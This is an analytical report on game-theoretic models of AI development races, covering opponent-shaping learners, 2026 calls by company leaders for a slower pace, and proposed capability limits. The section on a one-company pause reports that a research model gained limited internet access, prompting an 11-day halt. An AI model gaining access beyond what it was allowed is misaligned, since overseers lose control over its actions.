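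The results also call for caution because they leave out the roughly 37 percent of large random games that have no pure equilibrium, and because real races are not randomly drawn games. Games that unfold over several rounds contain many ties, because two strategies that differ only in situations that never arise earn the same payoff. The full example race is such a game, so the theorems for games without ties don't apply to it directly.

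### Few companies, few races and changing stakes

Most of these guarantees describe what happens after unlimited repetition of the same game. For low-regret learning, it is possible to calculate how much repetition is enough. If a company uses multiplicative weights with the best η, and can work out after each race what every strategy would have earned, its average regret after T races is at most √(ln k/(2T)) of the payoff range, where k is the number of strategies. For the two-strategy race at 60 percent risk, that gives:

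| Races completed | Largest possible average regret, share of payoff range | In points per race |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 14.1 |
| 20 | 13% | 7.1 |
| 100 | 6% | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 1.0 |

After five races, the guarantee still allows an average loss of 14 points out of a range of 54, or about 26 percent. With ten strategies instead of two, it allows 48 percent. A company may lose much less than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

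A race towards a decisive technology might happen only once. Companies could learn from a series of smaller contests, such as successive model releases, but the series may end early. If each round has a 1 percent chance that one side wins permanently or a disaster stops everyone, the chance of reaching round 1,000 is about one in 23,000. The blind search, which needs roughly 1,000 rounds to find an equilibrium for five companies, would then almost never finish.

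While companies are still learning, their play can be very different from the equilibrium. In the nine-round race at 60 percent risk, companies that start Safe and add one Unsafe round at each revision still earn 49.6 each after three revisions, compared with 27.2 at the equilibrium. A forecast based on the equilibrium would therefore be badly wrong if the race ended after three revisions, while extrapolating from those revisions would give the wrong forecast for a longer race.

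The stakes also change as AI becomes more capable. Suppose a company has run ten races at 10 percent maximum risk against a rival that always plays Safe. Unsafe would have earned it 50.4 points more per race than Safe. The maximum risk then jumps to 90 percent, and Safe becomes better by 46.8 points per race. If the company judges strategies by their total points, Safe comes out ahead only after 11 races at the new risk. The company could give more weight to recent results, but it would then react more to luck.

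The equilibrium prediction is most reliable when one strategy is dominant, as Unsafe is at 10 percent risk. A company then only has to try both strategies often enough to learn which has the higher payoff, and that ranking holds whatever its rival learns. At 60 percent risk, predicting the outcome requires knowing the companies' starting beliefs and learning rules as well as the payoffs.

Biggar and colleagues propose replacing equilibrium as the basic prediction with a description of where the replicator equation eventually leads from each starting point, including any cycles. This fits the regulator and the company better than an equilibrium they never reach, but it still describes the long run and assumes that the players follow the replicator equation. For a short race between a few companies, it is more useful to calculate the path over the first few rounds under several plausible learning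 rules and see which features the resulting paths share.

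## Actors who influence rivals' learning or change the rules

A forecast of the first few rounds of a race still assumes that each company takes its rivals' learning as given, chooses from the modeller's list of moves and faces fixed payoffs. Real companies can break all three assumptions. A company may hold back partly to teach its rival that restraint is worthwhile. It may do something that is neither Safe nor Unsafe, such as letting in outside inspectors. It may also ask a government for a law that changes how much each company gains from moving fast.

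### A learner that expects its rival to learn

An ordinary learning program changes its strategy in whatever direction would raise its payoff if the rival's strategy stayed the same. A program that uses opponent shaping also accounts for how its change will affect the rival's next change. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such learning rule, called LOLA.

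Let θ₁ and θ₂ be numbers that describe the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their average payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in proportion to the slope ∂V₁/∂θ₁. A LOLA learner changes it in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here η is the size of the rival's learning steps. The first bracket is what the player gains when the rival's strategy shifts slightly. The second is how much the player's own strategy changes the slope the rival learns from. The extra term is large when the player can steer its rival in a direction that benefits the player.

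Foerster and colleagues tried this on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. In a single round the extra term is zero, because the rival loses 1 by cooperating whatever the player does, so the player can influence the rival's learning only when the game is repeated.

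Suppose a player cooperates with probability *a* after the rival has cooperated and *b* after it has defected, while the rival simply cooperates with probability *y*. Over a long game, the slope of the rival's payoff is 2(*a* − *b*) − 1, so the rival learns to cooperate only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than one half. If *a*, *b* and *y* all start at 0.5 and η is 0.2, the player's slopes are:

| Player's probability of cooperating | Ordinary slope | Extra term | Total for a LOLA learner |
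|---|---|---|---|
| After the rival cooperated (*a*) | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| After the rival defected (*b*) | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.3 |

An ordinary learner cooperates less and less in both situations until it always defects. The LOLA learner moves towards tit-for-tat, which starts with cooperation and then copies the rival's last move. After two updates with a step size of 0.2, *a* is 63 percent and *b* is zero, and the rival starts to cooperate more.

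In the actual experiments, both players could react to what each of them had done in the previous round. Average payoffs per round were:

| Players | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA against an ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA learners | −1.04 | −1.04 |

A player does better here by switching to LOLA, whichever kind of rival it faces. Pairs of LOLA learners also settled in matching pennies, playing the equilibrium about 99 percent of the time, whereas ordinary learners never did. A regulator and a company that both learned this way might therefore stop cycling between inspection and corner-cutting.

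### When shaping becomes exploitation

If the worked example continues, the player begins to exploit the rival. By the eleventh update, the rival cooperates 99 percent of the time, while the player's probability of responding to cooperation with cooperation has dropped back to just over half. The player now averages about −0.55 and the rival about −1.95. The player then takes the exploitation too far, and the rival begins to defect again.

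A more careful exploiter would keep *a* at 51 percent and *b* at zero. The rival then gets −1.98 by always cooperating and −2 by always defecting, so it learns to cooperate for a gain of only 0.02. The exploiter gets −0.51, well above the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation. In an AI race, the exploiter would be a company that slows down just often enough to keep its rivals slow.

The rival is vulnerable because it never tries to shape the player in return. LOLA assumes such a rival, and *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each LOLA learner expects to steer the other without having to adapt. Foerster and colleagues tested a more elaborate learner that expected to face LOLA. It earned −1.17 while its LOLA opponent earned −1.14, so anticipating LOLA gained it nothing. They leave open whether an opponent that searched more widely could exploit LOLA. Hammond and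 colleagues include extortion among the risks of advanced AI agents and recommend testing such agents against diverse opponents.

LOLA also requires information about the rival's strategy. In a game where players collect coins and taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player, about 80 percent of the coins LOLA learners picked up were their own colour when they had exact access to each other's strategies. When they had to infer the strategies from behaviour, the share was about 60 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from collecting coins indiscriminately. AI companies see much less of one another's behaviour than these programs did.

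Companies may still use cruder means to influence what rivals learn. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a "Race to the Top". New recruits are asked to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, Amodei reports, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. The method requires control over some of the feedback a rival receives, but not knowledge of the rival's strategy. The evidence, though, is one executive's account of his own company. Amodei also concedes that this influence works best when a company is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

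### Shaping in a simulated economy

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, tested a newer shaping method on InvestESG, a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each year, companies decide what share of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Extreme heat, heavy rain and drought destroy capital. They become more likely over time, but the companies' combined spending to date slows the increase, so each company would like the others to pay.

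The simulator's standard settings produced only a weak dilemma. Even investors who cared almost entirely about companies' environmental records barely changed the outcome. Duque and colleagues therefore multiplied the effectiveness of climate spending by a constant, α. For a simplified version, they prove that spending benefits the group but not the company that pays when α is within a middle range. If α is lower, spending is a waste for everyone, and if it is higher, self-interest is enough to make companies spend. They tried values of 1, 50, 70 and 100 and chose 70, where different incentives led to clearly different behaviour.

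Their method, Advantage Alignment, changes the score that tells a learner which actions to repeat. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the player's average result in that situation. Ordinary learners use only their own advantage. The new score is

own advantage now + βγ × (sum of own past advantages) × (others' advantages now)

where the sum gives less weight to older results. With the study's values, βγ is 0.18. Suppose an action costs a company 1 and brings the others a total of 4. If the company's past advantages add up to 3, the score is −1 + 0.18 × 3 × 4 = 1.16, and the company learns to repeat the action. If they add up to −3, the score is −3.16 and it learns to avoid it. Players therefore help others after doing well and withhold help after doing badly, which gives the others a reason to treat them well.

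Companies and investors trained in this way ended with the highest total wealth of any group, and wealth was spread more evenly among the companies. They also spent the least on climate protection, concentrating their spending at the moments of greatest risk, while ordinary learners spent erratically throughout. An alternative, training everyone to maximise the total reward, no longer found good strategies with more than two companies and two investors. Advantage Alignment still worked in tests with up to ten players.

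These results are weaker evidence about self-interested rivals than they look. All five companies shared one set of learned parameters, and all three investors shared another, so no shaper faced a rival with a different learning rule. Sharing parameters made the ordinary learners worse, however, so it can't explain the whole advantage. Duque and colleagues also show that errors early in training make past advantages look too high, which pushes every player towards helping the others. Some of the cooperation may therefore come from estimation error. They stopped training after 70 million steps because performance fell beyond that point, so there is some doubt about how stable the good outcome is.

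The study also sets α so that climate spending is 70 times as effective as in the calibrated model, so the setup is useful as a test problem but not as a forecast. The study's method is more relevant to AI races than its results are, because InvestESG has no prize for finishing first.

### The September call for a slower pace

The events of 2026 are a rough test of whether models of AI races include the right moves. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. It describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. It also says the tools for a joint slowdown don't yet exist, so in game-theoretic terms the signatories wanted to add a move. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety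 slowdown* (2026) used the standard prisoner's dilemma to describe their situation.

On September 12, Amodei published a plan for slower development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed its direction within nine hours.

Their agreement doesn't show which game they are in. In a stag hunt, each company wants to slow down if the others will. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each would rather race but gains if its rivals slow down, so it too has a reason to call for everyone to slow down. An observer could tell the games apart by whether a company stays slow after its rivals have slowed, when nobody can force it to. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. A refusal wouldn't show which game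 they are in either, because racing is the best response to a racing rival in both.

Statements can still affect companies' choices when there are two equilibria. In the 60 percent version of the example race, a convincing statement could raise a company's estimate of the probability that its rival will play Safe above the 68 percent threshold.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps, each of which changes a different part of the game:

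1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. This changes what rivals and governments can observe, and Anthropic committed to it alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This changes the rules and, for legal reasons, partly depends on governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, which brings in more players.

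Fudenberg and Koh suggested the first step because rivals can respond only to a breach they can see. But observation can also help a rival catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A model of transparency should therefore treat information about whether a rival is ahead separately from information about how it got there.

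Amodei also argues that, in the second step, companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. Estimates of that lead vary widely. Because of this limit, Gan's rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months is closer to Amodei's proposal than the common rule, which is safer but causes a much longer delay.

Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, also point to obstacles involving other players, namely President Trump's opposition and the stock-market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI were planning, although OpenAI had postponed its own. Most of the models above leave out investors and treat the government either as a rival state or as a regulator seeking compliance.

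### A pause by one company

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause began eight days after the call.

A company can stop in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where its speed may fall to zero, but not in a model where it can only play Safe or Unsafe, because Safe still moves it forward one step. The pause shows that a company will sometimes stop without an agreement when its own systems fail.

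OpenAI's 11-day delay is weak evidence against models in which companies race hard. In Gan's main calculation, a lone company that delays by a month loses about 2.75 percent of what it stands to gain, so one that delays by 11 days loses about 1 percent. A company in that model would accept the 11-day delay if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The model also leaves out other reasons OpenAI had to fix the problem, such as its reputation and legal liability. A pause of several months while rivals pulled ahead would be much harder to reconcile with the model.

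### Agreed limits on capability

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

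This resembles the pacing profile in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but real companies would first have to agree on how to measure the threshold.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss and published OpenAI's own figures. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pachocki admits that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

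Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), matching the disclosure with its own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. The exchange looks like the first round of tit-for-tat, with one company cooperating and the other responding in kind. But a single exchange is consistent with many strategies, and both companies may simply have wanted the publicity.

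Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which it doesn't measure. This shift could offset much of the limit's effect. Suppose each unit of computing power adds 1 to capability if a company spends it on pretraining and 0.8 if it spends it on reinforcement learning. With 10 units, the company puts everything into pretraining and gains 10. If a limit stops pretraining after 4 units, the company moves the other 6 to reinforcement learning and gains 8.8, so a 60 percent cut in pretraining reduces the capability gain by only 12 percent.

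A racing model with a single speed can't represent this response, because it has only one thing to limit. The model would need to give companies at least two ways to advance, and modellers would need data on how well one replaces the other. Some of that data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its computing power, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. In Gan's model, companies choose how to divide their computing power, and the 50 percent share for capability research is an assumption.

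These proposals show that companies put effort into changing the rules of competition, which almost no racing model allows, but they are not evidence that development has slowed. Unlike these proposals, the White House Accord does not change the reward for speed.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics object to the word "race". In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan says the word oversimplifies what the two countries are doing. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, calls it a rationalisation for US policies such as building power plants and limiting regulation. On this view, modellers who describe AI development as a race help the people who want one.

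The objection is strongest for those who believe the real situation is a stag hunt, as the example race shows. At 60 percent risk, a company that puts the chance of a Safe rival at 75 percent plays Safe. If talk of a race lowers its estimate to 60 percent, it plays Unsafe. The rival sees this and soon does the same, so the talk comes true although no payoff has changed. At 10 percent risk, the talk makes no difference because Unsafe is dominant.

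Avoiding the word "race" wouldn't remove the prize, however, and *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of AI companies, describes the pressure from inside those companies. Racing models are also useful to people who want to slow down, because they identify conditions under which restraint is stable. Researchers could measure how much the label matters by giving all participants the same payoffs and describing the game as a race to half of them and as a shared project to the rest.

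Chan also argues that American companies focus on reaching AGI first, while China mostly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals and government services. Edelman agrees that their aims differ but thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in China's politics and economics than in America's.

A race can continue even when the rivals have different aims. In RAND's two-country model, with a shared cost of 10 and the same odds as before, accelerating is worth a quarter of the difference in value between first and second place. If the United States values first place at 80 more than second, it gains 20 by accelerating, which exceeds the cost. If China values first place at only 20 more, it gains 5, which is less than the cost, so it would hold back if the United States did. But the United States accelerates anyway, so both countries bear the cost whatever China does, and China gains 5 by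 following.

If accelerating added more than 5 to China's costs, which RAND's model rules out, China would stay out of the race. The race would then be among American companies, as Chan suggests it largely is, and fear of China would be a poor reason for them to keep up their pace. A cautious American planner could reply that China's aims may change as AGI comes closer, and that the American lead, which Edelman puts at three to 18 months, may be short.

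### Checking whether a result survives

Modellers can't foresee every new move, but they can test how much a result depends on their modelling choices, for instance by repeating the analysis with other learning rules and other orders of payoffs. At 60 percent risk, an industry that starts out 70 percent Safe becomes all Safe under the replicator equation, but under random copying among ten companies it is Unsafe most of the time in the long run. The prediction of Unsafe play at 10 percent risk holds under both rules.

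This check is quick for small tables but slow for trained strategies. Five learning rules, four payoff orders, three levels of risk and ten random starting points make 600 runs. Duque and colleagues report roughly four hours per run on one graphics processor, so 600 runs would take about 100 days. Another shaping method they considered needs about 48 hours per run even on the coin game, which would bring the total to more than three years.

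Reporting regret requires training a new best response for every player, and it doesn't show whether a player is being exploited. The rival that always cooperates with the careful exploiter has no regret, because every alternative would lower its payoff, but that payoff is barely higher than under mutual defection. Modellers should therefore also report how each player's payoff compares with its payoff under mutual restraint.

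Searching by simulation finds missing moves, such as the single Unsafe round that beats Always Safe, but only if the simulator's rules already permit them. Training on the example race cannot produce an outside evaluator or a published loss curve. People have to add those moves, drawing on role-playing exercises or the news, and then guess what each one is worth. Each added move also makes the payoff table larger.

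When several models remain plausible, a regulator can choose the policy whose worst result is least bad, a rule known as minimax regret. Suppose half of all companies start out Safe, the regulator doesn't know the maximum risk, and it can fine companies that always play Unsafe. Each company ends up with the following payoff after fines:

| Fine | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk | Largest shortfall from the best policy |
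|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 27.2 | 59 | 31.8 |
| 22 | 39.2 | 59 | 59 | 22.0 |
| 56 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 2.2 |

The fine of 56 is a small mistake if the risk is 10 percent, but it protects the companies from a much larger loss if the risk is 60 percent. With this approach, the regulator knowingly gives up the best policy for some cases. The choice also depends on which models are on the list and whose payoffs count.

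That result no longer holds if a company can also choose to play Unsafe in eight rounds out of nine, because the fine applies only to companies that always play Unsafe. The regulator could instead fine any company that plays Unsafe even once. In a nine-round race, a fine of 56 would still be enough at all three levels of risk, because a company can gain at most about 51 by abandoning mutual Safe play. But inspectors would then have to detect a single round of Unsafe development rather than a consistent pattern.
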